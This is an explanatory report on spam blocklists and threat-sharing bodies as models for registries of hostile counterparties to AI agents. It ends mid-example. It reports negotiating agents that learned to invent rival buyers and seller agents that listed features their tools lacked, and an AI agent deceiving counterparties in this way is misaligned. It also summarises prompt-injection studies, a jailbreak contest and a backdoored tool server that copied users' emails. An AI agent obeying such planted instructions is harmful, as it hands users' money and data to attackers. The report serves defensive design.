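# Spam blocklists and cybersecurity threat sharing as precedents for registries of hostile counterparties to AI agents

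## What problem would a shared registry of hostile counterparties solve?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as browsing, buying or negotiating. Its counterparties are the people, websites, other agents and tool servers it deals with. A tool server is a program that gives agents an extra ability, such as sending email. A hostile counterparty tries to exploit the agent, usually to get its user's money or data. A hostile-counterparty registry would be a shared list of parties that others have reported for such exploitation, which agents would consult before or during an interaction.

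Computer security has older versions of the idea. Email operators have shared lists of spam sources, called blocklists, since 1997. Companies in the same industry warn one another about attackers through membership bodies called information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Researchers have measured how well these arrangements work, and their results are a guide to what agents could expect from a registry.

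### Three ways to exploit an agent

A seller's agent can lie. *EvoEmo* (2025) describes an experiment that evolved negotiating agents by selecting for payoff, such as the final sale price. The sellers developed manipulative tactics. The paper's example is a seller that invents another interested buyer to push up the price. But a bad bargain isn't always exploitation. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that users with weaker agents lose significant sums to stronger ones in ordinary haggling, and a registry that listed every hard bargainer would be useless.

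A web page can exploit an agent without any conversation. Language models read their developer's instructions and outside text as one stream, with no reliable boundary between the two, so an agent may obey a command it finds in a page. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports about 15,400 confirmed instructions of this kind, found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses and two further sources. On one site, 359 pages contained an instruction to send the user to a different domain. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser never displays. Many were defensive, with some 4,000 meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 to identify AI visitors. In its own scan, Google found pranks, self-promotion and a few commands to delete all the files on the user's machine. Most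 of the instructions it found were crude, but the number of malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

The third case is a tool server. In September 2025 somebody uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm, the public library of JavaScript software. It let agents send email and posed as a product of the email company Postmark. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, its author built trust over 15 versions and then, in version 1.0.16, added a backdoor that copied users' emails to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the change took a single line of code and that the copied emails included password reset links. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* put the package's downloads at more than 1,500 a week.

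### Why the same trick works again

A swindler has to adapt to differences between people, but AI agents differ much less because many deployments run copies of the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one adversarial prompt can set off all such copies at once. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that errors on forecasting questions had a correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model and 0.40 between agents running different ones. If the correlation is ρ, N forecasters are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten copies of one model therefore count as roughly 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models as 2.2.

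Falling for a trick differs from making a wrong forecast, but researchers have tested tricks directly too. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe a prize competition they ran, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with planted text. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Even low success rates are useful to an attacker, who can discard the failures and reuse what works. When the organisers reran a sample of successful attacks, those that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again at least half the time. The 44 sampled attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. One template, which presents the task as a simulation with a fake control panel,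 worked with small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The contest made attacks look more effective than they would otherwise be, because attackers could see the agent's whole conversation beforehand, and its models date from 2025. Attacks also transferred unevenly between models. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, so a report from the user of a weak model may not reliably indicate the danger to a strong one. On the open web, however, attackers already reuse their material heavily. Khodayari and colleagues traced 95% of the planted instructions they found to 54 templates.

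Agents' lack of memory makes the problem worse. A person cheated by a shop does not go back, but an agent often starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, as Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents*. Unless somebody has kept a note of the last encounter, the agent will deal with the same party again. Some developers do build such notes, as Anthropic does by having its coding agents pass written artifacts from one session to the next. But these notes serve only one project or user, and attackers can exploit them. Microsoft describes a hypothetical finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post and, weeks later, gets a manipulated recommendation for a supplier.

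Suppose 1,000 agents each lose $20 to the same trick, so the attacker collects $20,000. No single user has much reason to spend an hour investigating a $20 loss, and the thousandth victim is as unprepared as the first. If the first victim had immediately reported the attacker to a registry, and the other 999 agents had checked it, the total loss would have been $20. With a real registry, the loss would fall between these two amounts, depending largely on the registry's speed.

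This arithmetic leaves out two difficulties. A report doesn't recover the first victim's money, so only others benefit from it. The victim also has to notice the attack before it can report it. In most of the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues designed, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it.

### Manipulated agents in a test market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated market, built at Microsoft, to test how easily counterparties mislead a shopping agent. Assistant agents acted for customers, and service agents acted for businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The assistant searched a catalogue, exchanged messages with businesses, received proposals and paid.

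To test manipulation, the researchers varied a business's description of itself. An honest description served as the control. The five dishonest ones used fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, a false system instruction to choose this business, and a false emergency alert that its rivals were under investigation. The researchers measured how many payments the manipulating business received, out of a possible three, averaged over five runs.

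Results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost entirely unaffected by the tactics. The manipulator typically received less than one payment from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it received 1.6 from Gemini with the false emergency in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did far worse, and false instructions often diverted all of their payments to the manipulator. Fake credentials and invented reviews also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

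Resistance to known tactics does not settle whether a registry is needed. A more robust model protects all of its users without any list, and the frontier models of 2025 already resisted most of these tactics. But Huang, Payne and colleagues, in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a sequel from Microsoft, looked for strategies unlike those a model has met before, and broke agents with them. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) set buyers against sellers who begged, insulted or refused to yield, and in at least one of these settings even GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort gained almost nothing.

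Newer models can also fail when sellers simply exaggerate. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram to learn which could answer each of 360 questions per platform. Buyer agents running Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol then chose tools from short descriptions. Seller agents rewrote those descriptions 19 times, instructed only to get their tool selected more often. When the sellers ran on any of four other models, they exaggerated mildly and the buyers did about as well as before. When the sellers ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, they copied one another and listed features their tools lacked, until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools. The buyers' success on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. On Instagram it fell from 77% to 40%.

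The researchers ran every question in that market in a new session, as deployed agents often do with their tasks, and withheld vendor names and usage counts so that buyers could not choose by reputation. The experiment therefore fairly represents a market without shared experience, but neither it nor Microsoft's experiment measures how much a registry would have helped. Tang and colleagues recommend that platforms publish what each tool returned when it ran. They also cite earlier work in which warnings to the buyer had little effect, which is a reason for a registry to name the party to avoid instead of urging general caution.

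Their sellers are an awkward case for any registry, because somebody would have to decide how much exaggeration counts as hostile. Nobody had told them to deceive, and most of them overstated a tool that did work. But one sold a database of seller contacts that couldn't answer any of the questions, and won customers only in rounds when it posed as a product scraper.

### Four measures of a registry

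Suppose that agents deal with 10,000 parties, of which 100 are hostile, and that a registry lists 80. The numbers are invented.

| | Hostile | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not listed | 40 | 9,880 | 9,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Coverage* is the share of real threats that the registry contains, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Nobody knows how many hostile parties exist, so researchers have to estimate coverage by comparing the registry with another source.

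A *false positive* is an innocent party on the list, or an identifier that a hostile party shares with innocent ones, such as the address of a marketplace where one seller among thousands cheats. The table has 20 false positives. They make up 25% of the registry's 80 entries, which is the rate an agent needs when deciding whether to trust a warning. They are also 0.2% of the 9,900 innocent parties, which is the rate an honest shopkeeper needs to judge the risk of being wrongly listed. A registry's operator will prefer to advertise the second rate, which can be low even when the first is high because innocent parties vastly outnumber hostile ones.

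The search for planted instructions is a real example. Khodayari and colleagues searched an archive of public web pages, their main source, for suspicious phrases. They flagged 20,350 pages and confirmed 9,676 after checking. Just over half of the flagged pages were false alarms, often tutorials or articles about prompt injection, even though false alarms made up only about nine in every million addresses searched. Google likewise found that most matches in a naive search were benign.

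*Latency* is the delay between the start of a threat and its appearance on the list. According to ThaiCERT, the malicious version of postmark-mcp came out on 17 September 2025. Its entry in OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, dates from 26 September (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). The latency was nine days, for a package with more than a thousand downloads a week.

*Free-riding* means using shared reports without contributing any. If 1,000 deployments consult the registry and only 50 have ever filed a report, 95% are free-riders. The reports they don't file lower coverage and lengthen latency for everyone. Their use of the list does no direct harm, since reading it does not use it up.

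### Identity and conduct

An agent registry identifies AI agents or the services they use, but it may hold no record of how they have behaved. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that decentralized identifiers establish an agent's identity but not its reputation, and that the certificates behind secure websites authenticate a domain but not its owner's conduct. ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agents that the paper studies, accordingly keeps separate registries for identity and reputation.

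A hostile counterparty can pass an identity check. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) documents 33 structural vulnerabilities across three agent marketplaces in production. In one attack, the attacker writes in the listing for a payment service that marketplace policy requires payments to go through a certain account, which belongs to the attacker. Several widely used commercial models followed the instruction. The transactions carried valid signatures and left a normal-looking audit trail.

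For postmark-mcp, records of identity and conduct would each have caught something the other missed. A reliable identity record would have exposed the package from its first day, because Postmark had never published it. A conduct record would have shown 15 clean versions before the malicious one. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes the wider pattern, known among practitioners as a rug pull, in which a tool server changes its behaviour after gaining trust but keeps its name. The OSV entry for postmark-mcp handles this by recording the version in which the package turned malicious.

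A registry still has to tie conduct to an identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that weighs the future income from a good reputation against the one-off gain from cheating and starting again under a new identity. When starting again is easy, reputation no longer deters cheating. A blocklist is more vulnerable to this than a system of good ratings, because a newcomer must earn good ratings but is absent from a blocklist by default, just like an innocent party.

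## How do DNS-based email blocklists work?

Operators usually publish email blocklists through the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn a name such as example.com into a numerical IP address. A list published this way is called a DNSBL. When a message arrives, the receiving mail server looks up a specially built name, and the reply shows whether the sender's address is on the list. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010), also known as RFC 5782, describes the procedure.

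### A single lookup

Suppose that a mail server uses a list called bad.example.com and receives a connection from the IP address 192.0.2.99.

1. The server takes the sender's IP address from the connection. A spammer can write anything in a message's "From" line but can't easily fake the address at the other end of a live connection.
2. The server reverses the four numbers, which gives 99.2.0.192.
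3. It appends the name of the list, known as its zone, to get 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
4. It sends an ordinary DNS query for the IP address that belongs to this name.
5. If the sender is on the list, the reply is a code such as 127.0.0.2. Otherwise the reply is that no such name exists.

The server has to reverse the numbers because an IP address starts with the network and ends with the individual machine, while a DNS name starts with the most specific part. This order lets an operator cover all 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2 with a single wildcard entry, `*.2.0.192.bad.example.com`. For lists of domains, the server puts the suspect domain in front of the zone without reversing it.

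The code a blocklist returns has the form of an IP address because DNS replies to this kind of query always do. Operators use numbers beginning with 127, which computers reserve for referring to themselves, so a program that mistakes the code for a real address won't send traffic to another machine. By convention, 127.0.0.2 means "listed". A list with several categories can give each its own code, or add the codes into one. In Levine's example, a final 2 stands for one category and a final 4 for another, so an address in both gets 127.0.0.6. A separate text record can give the reason for the entry, and the receiving server can pass that text to the sender when it refuses the message.

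Servers save DNS replies for a period that the list's operator sets. This caching makes repeat lookups faster, but it also delays updates. If a server keeps replies for five minutes, and the operator lists an address one minute after the server looked it up, the server will treat the address as unlisted for four more minutes. Levine therefore advises operators to set the period according to how quickly the list changes. It might be several days for a list of home internet connections and a few minutes for a list of active spam sources.

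A lookup usually takes a few milliseconds and uses fewer resources than a statistical spam filter or a virus scan, according to the *Frequently asked questions* of Spamhaus, one of the oldest blocklist operators. An AI agent typically needs seconds to produce one step of its work, so it could check a registry before every interaction with almost no loss of speed.

The method also works for identifiers other than IP addresses. Spamhaus' *Available Zones* lists codes for malicious files, which a server looks up by their hash (a short fingerprint of the contents), and for cryptocurrency wallets that have appeared in spam. Agents install software and send payments, so they could use these entries more directly than a list of mail servers. Another zone lists domains that Spamhaus first saw less than 24 hours ago, with a code for roughly how many hours ago. Recipients can use it to treat new domains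 more cautiously, though a listing doesn't imply that a domain is malicious.

Frequent lookups reduce privacy because they reveal information to the list's operator. Levine notes that operators have used their query logs to estimate how much mail particular addresses send. If agents queried a central registry before every purchase, its operator could learn a good deal about who does business with whom. Organisations that query a DNSBL heavily usually download the whole list and query their own copy, which also keeps their queries private.

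### How addresses get on and off a list

Many entries come from spam traps, which are email addresses that no real person uses for correspondence. Nobody has a good reason to write to them, so the mail they receive is strong evidence of spamming. Unlike victims' reports, traps do not depend on a victim noticing the attack. A registry's operator could run decoy agents for the same purpose.

Operators also list addresses by inference from this evidence. Abusix's *Production Zones* describes a list that uses one code for addresses that have a very low reputation or are near machines that hit the company's traps, and another for entries that staff added by hand. A recipient can use the codes to treat a suspicious nearby address more leniently than a known spammer's.

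Other entries start with a report. Spamhaus runs a public portal where anyone can submit suspicious addresses, domains, links or the full source of an email. A report can also prompt an operator to test a machine for security holes. In *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (RFC 6471), Lewis and Sergeant (2012) say that operators must not run such tests without a specific reason, such as a user's complaint or a message to a trap. RFC 6471 is the closest thing the field has to a code of practice, and Levine (2025) still refers network operators to it.

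Policy lists contain addresses that should never deliver mail directly to other people's servers, even if those addresses have never sent spam. Home internet connections are one example, because their users normally send mail through a provider. Infected home computers are a major source of spam, so a server that refuses direct mail from all such connections blocks much of it without having to identify the infected machines.

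Lewis and Sergeant recommend that entries expire unless the reason for them persists. An automated list that detects spam quickly can use a short expiry because it will soon catch a spammer who starts again. For the same reason, it can remove an address on request with no questions asked, as long as it limits repeated requests. Lists that people compile by hand need periodic review. Operators should answer removal requests within two days and must do so within seven. They must not charge for removal, because charging would come close to running a protection racket.

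### The main Spamhaus lists

The main Spamhaus lists cover most of these policies.

| List | What it contains | Usual size | How entries arise | How entries end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | Addresses and ranges that spammers use or control | 30,000 to 40,000 entries | Staff investigate | The network's owner requests removal |
| Combined Spam Sources (CSS) | Addresses that send low-reputation mail | 2 to 4 million entries | Automated detection | Usually three days after the last detection, or earlier on request |
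| Exploits Blocklist (XBL) | Infected or hijacked machines | About 2 million entries | Automated detection | Some time after the bad behaviour stops |
| Policy Blocklist (PBL) | Addresses that should not deliver mail directly | Over 1.4 billion addresses | Networks and Spamhaus supply ranges | The operator of a genuine mail server excludes its address |
| Domain Blocklist (DBL) | Domains linked to spam, phishing or malware | No published figure | Mostly automated detection | When the domain stops matching the criteria |

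A mail server can check the first four lists together through a combined zone called ZEN, which Spamhaus designed to return a separate code for each list that contains the address.

The size of each list is a poor measure of how much abuse it has found. According to Spamhaus' *Policy Blocklist (PBL)* page, the PBL covers almost 40% of the usable addresses in IPv4, the older and still common form of IP address, and the addresses on it are not necessarily bad. Spamhaus says the operator of a small mail server can have its address excluded in about 15 minutes if the address is permanent and properly set up. The SBL is tiny by comparison, but each entry is based on an investigation. A registry for agents could likewise look impressive by listing whole categories of untested parties.

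Spamhaus' *Combined Spam Sources (CSS)* page reports 300,000 to 400,000 new entries a day, too many for any team of investigators to process by hand. If the list's size stays roughly constant, the average entry lasts between 5 and 13 days.

Addresses on the XBL usually belong to victims. Spamhaus' *Exploits Blocklist (XBL)* page describes them as legitimate addresses that others have hijacked, for example through malware or a free VPN app that secretly routes strangers' traffic through the user's device. The DBL also separates criminals from victims, with different codes for a criminal's own domain and a legitimate domain that criminals have abused. AI agents would need the same distinction, since an honest shop's website can contain an instruction planted without the owner's knowledge.

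Spamhaus does not reveal exactly what triggers an XBL entry, because spammers would use the information to avoid detection. Lewis and Sergeant ask operators to publish their criteria for listing and removal, but allow them to withhold the precise algorithms and the locations of their spam traps.

Listing identifiers one at a time also fails when spammers can easily replace them. Under IPv6, the newer form of IP address, a provider commonly gives each customer a block of at least 2^64 addresses, so a spammer could use a new one for every message. The CSS therefore lists whole blocks of 2^64 addresses, according to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*. If a provider splits a block between several customers, one customer's spam can get the others listed too.

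When a network persistently ignores notices about its spammers, Spamhaus may add the network's own infrastructure, or even all its addresses, to the SBL. This puts pressure on the provider but risks blocking its innocent customers. The SBL also has "informational" entries, which warn a network about poor behaviour but don't lead to blocking.

### The receiving server decides

The administrator of the receiving server chooses which DNSBLs to query and what to do with the replies, so a listing doesn't block mail by itself. According to Spamhaus, the server can reject a message from a listed address immediately, or accept it and tag it for further filtering. If the server rejects the message during delivery, the sender at least learns what went wrong and can try to fix a mistaken listing.

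A server can also combine the list with other evidence, which spam filters commonly do by adding up scores. Suppose a server gives a message three points if its sender is on the CSS and two if its wording is suspicious, and rejects anything with five points. It will then reject a message from a listed address only if the wording is also suspicious.

The right response also depends on what the recipient is protecting. A mail server can reasonably refuse direct connections from addresses on the PBL, but a website that did the same would shut out many ordinary visitors. Spamhaus warns against using the PBL this way.

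A registry for agents could work the same way, by supplying evidence and leaving the decision to each user or developer. An agent shopping with a $20 limit might ask its user before buying from a listed seller, while an agent with access to a company's bank account might refuse. People with different tolerances for risk could then share a list without having to agree on how much exaggeration makes a seller hostile.

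This separation is weaker in practice because few people examine their settings. Lewis and Sergeant insist that responsibility for filtering remains with the administrator, but they report that tens of thousands of sites may use a popular list without monitoring it properly. If most recipients reject listed senders automatically, the operator's opinion works much like a ban. The developer of a widely used agent could have an even larger effect by choosing one default for every copy.

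### From the Realtime Blackhole List to Spamhaus

In 1997 two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began recording addresses that had sent them spam. As word spread, they distributed the first shared list as a routing feed, the format routers use to tell one another where to send traffic. The feed gave networks less choice than a DNS-based list does, because a network that used it blocked all traffic from a listed address, including web traffic. Many managers wanted to block only email and weren't prepared to use a routing feed, so Rand and Vixie created a DNS version, which soon became more popular. The list became known as the Realtime Blackhole List, and the organisation behind it was the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS).

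Lewis and Sergeant recount that the original list worked well against spam from fixed addresses, so spammers started sending their messages through other people's badly secured servers. Many of these were open relays, which forward mail for anyone. Other people then started lists of open relays, and disagreements over their methods led to further lists.

Iverson, in *Status of relays.radparker.com*, describes founding a DNS-based blocklist (DNSBL) in early 1999 as an alternative to a list called ORBS. Iverson writes that the operator of ORBS probed servers without permission, argued with people on the list and included servers that weren't open relays. Iverson tested a server only after it had sent spam, published the evidence and removed any entry on request. The new list protected an estimated 350,000 mailboxes at its peak. Later in 1999 it became part of MAPS, which the security company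 Trend Micro eventually acquired, while ORBS collapsed under legal challenges. By 2012, Lewis and Sergeant knew of more than 700 public DNSBLs.

Even long-established lists can disappear. Michelle Sullivan founded SORBS, the Spam and Open Relay Blocking System, in 2001. Sullivan (2024), in *SORBS is gone*, announced that the security company Proofpoint was retiring the list after keeping it going for 13 years. The servers shut down on 5 June 2024. heise online's *Blocked out* called the reasons for the shutdown vague and reported fears that spammers, who had been interested in the project for years, might take it over. A takeover would be dangerous because whoever controls a list's domain controls the answers to everyone who still queries it.

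Steve Linford founded Spamhaus in 1998. In November 2026 it said that it protected 4.5 billion mailboxes, and that it analysed 7.5 million IP addresses and processed 3 million domains every 24 hours. Iverson notes that most blocklists no longer determine delivery on their own, so Spamhaus's lists are usually only one influence on what those mailboxes receive.

Access to Spamhaus data is becoming less anonymous. Spamhaus is phasing out the free public servers that anyone can query and directing small users to a free service that requires registration. Each registered user gets a key, which becomes part of the name that the server looks up, so Spamhaus can count each user's queries.

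### When a list dies

Closing a DNSBL doesn't stop people from querying it. In January 2007 Vixie reported that the original MAPS zone was still receiving significant traffic, although another zone had replaced it long before. Iverson found that a widely used mail program queried the old zone by default, which was one likely cause. *When DNSBLs Go Bad* (CircleID, 2015), whose author also wrote RFC 5782, explains more generally that most people who set up a mail server aren't email experts, so they copy a set of lists from friends and forget about it unless something goes badly wrong.

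If the operator empties the list, every query gets the reply "not listed". Mail still arrives, and careless administrators don't notice that they have lost some protection. The closure of SORBS briefly misled even HetrixTools, a company that monitors blocklists. When the SORBS zones were emptied, its system marked addresses as removed from SORBS, and the company explained the real cause two days later (HetrixTools, 2024).

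Other lists that shut down have answered "listed" for every address. The operators of AHBL, a popular list for over a decade, closed it in 2014 but kept receiving queries. In January 2015, exasperated, they listed every address. According to the article on CircleID, even this appeared to do little to reduce the queries.

The blocklist rbl.iprange.net went offline on 1 January 2018, and its operator later made it report every address as listed to force administrators to remove it from their settings. A network administrator wrote on the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators, that users had complained of outgoing mail bouncing. The list's website showed that the administrator's server wasn't listed, but its DNS replies showed that it was. Customers of a network that had done nothing wrong had their mail rejected because administrators elsewhere hadn't removed the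 list from their own servers.

The same thing can happen by accident. When a blocklist's operator lets its domain registration lapse, a speculator may buy the domain and set it to return an address for every query, usually to attract visitors to a page of advertisements. Many mail servers treat any returned address as a listing, so they start rejecting all incoming mail. Spam Resource's *Dead DNSBLs* (2020) warned administrators about two such lists.

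Lewis and Sergeant tell operators to announce a closure well ahead, preferably by a month or more, and never to list the entire internet. They suggest redirecting queries to reserved addresses where no server exists, which slows lookups without producing false listings, and keeping the domain registered indefinitely so nobody else can misuse it. The article on CircleID argues that listing everyone may be necessary to make neglected systems change. AHBL's experience is evidence against this, since the queries continued after it listed everyone. The tactic also risks blocking innocent senders.

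Live lists can cause similar failures. In April 2026 Spamhaus began returning an error code, 127.255.255.254, to users querying its free public servers through Oracle's network, where it could not tell one organisation's usage from another's. Spamhaus warned that a mail server that misread the code could bounce every incoming message. This mistake is easy to make because RFC 5782 tells servers to treat any returned address as a listing. A log on The Mail Archive shows a server refusing mail after it queried a blocklist through a public DNS service and mistook the resulting error code for a listing.

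A simple test catches all of these failures. By convention, every working list of IPv4 addresses contains 127.0.0.2 but not 127.0.0.1. If a server looks up both and finds only 127.0.0.2, the list is working. If it finds both, the list is matching every address, and if it finds neither, the list is empty or gone. The article on CircleID proposes that mail software run this test once a week and ignore any list that fails.

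Agent software would need a similar test, since most users will monitor a registry even less closely than mail administrators monitor their blocklists. Developers would also have to decide what an agent does when the test fails. A mail server can ignore a list that fails and rely on its other filters, but an agent about to send a large payment may have no other check, so it might do better to wait for its user.

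## How do organisations exchange threat indicators through ISACs, STIX and TAXII?

A DNSBL query returns little more than whether an address is on the list. A company under attack usually wants to know what the attackers did, when, and how sure the reporter is. Companies exchange these details as indicators, which are observable signs of a threat, such as an IP address, a domain or the hash of a malicious file. Many use ISACs, which control who receives the information. STIX is a standard format that lets software read an indicator, and TAXII is a protocol for publishing and fetching STIX data over the web.

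### Sharing among members

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, on protecting power grids, banks, telephone networks and other critical systems from attack. Private companies owned most of these systems, so the directive told officials to encourage the owners to create an information sharing and analysis center. The center would gather reports, remove sensitive details and pass the results to industry and government, but would have no role in regulation or law enforcement. The directive suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a model. It described a single center, but individual sectors set up their own.

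Financial firms opened their ISAC, FS-ISAC, in 1999. An applicant has to show that it is a financial institution, accept confidentiality rules and pay dues that rise with its size. This vetting keeps attackers out and makes members more willing to report embarrassing incidents. If a bank finds a fake copy of its login page, it can report the page without revealing its name to the other members. The center's analysts compare the report with others, add context and send out an alert.

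A closed sharing group doesn't automatically help outsiders. *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (CNAS, 2026), from a Washington think tank, recounts that a financial-sector sharing organisation learned of the ILOVEYOU virus in May 2000, hours before the US government, but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. The virus reached an estimated 10% of all internet-connected devices.

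Members often want to limit who receives a warning, because attackers who learn of it can change their methods. To do this, members mark the warning with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the protocol.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
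| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need it |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels are a convention that no technology enforces, so they work only among recipients who would lose something by breaking it. A registry open to millions of AI agents could hardly rely on them. A hostile seller could use its own agent to look itself up, and even an agent that kept the warning secret might reveal it by suddenly refusing a deal.

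### Legal protection for sharers

Companies used to have legal reasons not to disclose attacks. As CNAS explains, a company that reported a weakness in its systems could expose secrets to competitors, attract antitrust scrutiny or be sued by its shareholders. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce these risks.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a company that shares threat information under the Act, with the government or another company, is immune from lawsuits and antitrust liability for doing so. The information is also exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, so a competitor can't obtain it through a public records request. CNAS adds that regulators can't use the information against the company. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized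 Through January 2026* notes that the Act also limits the loss of legal privilege, which keeps a company's dealings with its lawyers confidential.

In return, companies must remove any personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat before they share, so they can still report the email address an attacker used. Sharing under the statute remains voluntary. A separate 2022 law requires some companies to report incidents to the government, but this reporting is one-way.

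The original Act ran for ten years and expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, when it lapsed again. On 3 February President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026, which applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A further stopgap moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

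In early November, the House version of the annual defense bill contained a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law, but the Senate version did not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Thirty-five business groups had just written to the negotiators to support the renewal. The main opponent is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and will support a long renewal only if Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies. The decision might pass to the new Congress in January, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

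It is unclear how much sharing depends on the Act. CNAS quotes a legislative staffer's guess that expiry would cut the flow of threat information by 80% to 90%. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote that article, leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence. In October 2026 he told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. Neither statement is a measurement, and the staffer was imagining a full expiry, while Daniel was describing a year in which the law was in force most of the time. Daniel did think the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share, and a new registry for agents would be just starting.

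Even a permanent Act would probably cover only part of such a registry. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI, although Daniel believes its definitions could cover much of what is needed. A domain that plants commands for agents looks like a cyber threat, but a seller who invents a rival buyer looks more like an ordinary liar, and a company that reported the lie might have no special protection. The Act also doesn't authorise boycotts, so competing developers could share evidence about a seller more safely than they could agree to refuse its business. This is another reason to leave the decision to each recipient, as DNSBLs do.

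### The proposed center for AI threats

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information on AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It was still a proposal in May 2026, when a study led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy discussed what might happen if the effort gained momentum (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) listed better sharing of threat information as a policy option. Several experts the GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI.

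AI companies have good reason to pool data. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that attackers already spread their work over several models. In a compromise of Mexican government and water systems that researchers discovered in February 2026, the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude. Each company probably saw only its own part of the operation.

The same study argues that a national center may be the wrong place to pool signals. Its budget would depend on politics, and a mandate as broad as that of existing ISACs could spread its staff too thin. Companies might also refuse to give a government body their most useful evidence, such as chat logs and records of a model's reasoning, because these contain private information. A national center would also miss much of what happens abroad. The study instead proposes an international Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which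 AI companies and cloud providers would pool signals and coordinate their response. It also proposes a standard format for alerts.

These proposals are mainly about agents that break into networks, whereas a registry of hostile counterparties would protect agents from the parties they deal with. The privacy problem would be at least as bad for the registry, because the evidence that a seller cheated an agent is often a conversation about what the agent's user wanted to buy.

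### From STIX 1 to STIX 2

An alert written for people is slow to use because someone has to read it and copy each address into a firewall. The Department of Homeland Security and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, developed STIX so that software could do this work. The first version appeared in 2012.

*Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains why STIX 1 was difficult to process. STIX 1 used XML, a verbose text format, and allowed objects inside other objects and several ways of describing the same threat. For example, the AlienVault OTX service put the suspicious address inside the indicator, while Hail a TAXII stored it separately and had the indicator refer to it. A program written for one arrangement could fail on the other, or treat two descriptions of one threat as separate threats.

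The standards body OASIS published STIX 2 in 2017. It uses JSON, a lighter format that most programmers already know, and its objects are separate and refer to one another by identifier. The change was disruptive because a TAXII server can't offer both versions, and many services kept publishing STIX 1 for years.

### One indicator, field by field

Here is an invented indicator in STIX 2.1, the version that OASIS approved in 2021. It warns about a fake login page.

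```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--3f1c9a52-7b0e-4d86-9a41-5c2e8f60b7d1",
  "created_by_ref": "identity--91d7c0be-2a5f-4e13-8b6d-0f4a7c35e928",
  "created": "2026-11-02T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-11-02T09:00:00.000Z",
  "name": "Fake bank login page",
  "pattern": "[domain-name:value = 'login.bank.example']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-11-02T08:30:00Z",
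  "valid_until": "2026-11-16T08:30:00Z",
  "confidence": 80,
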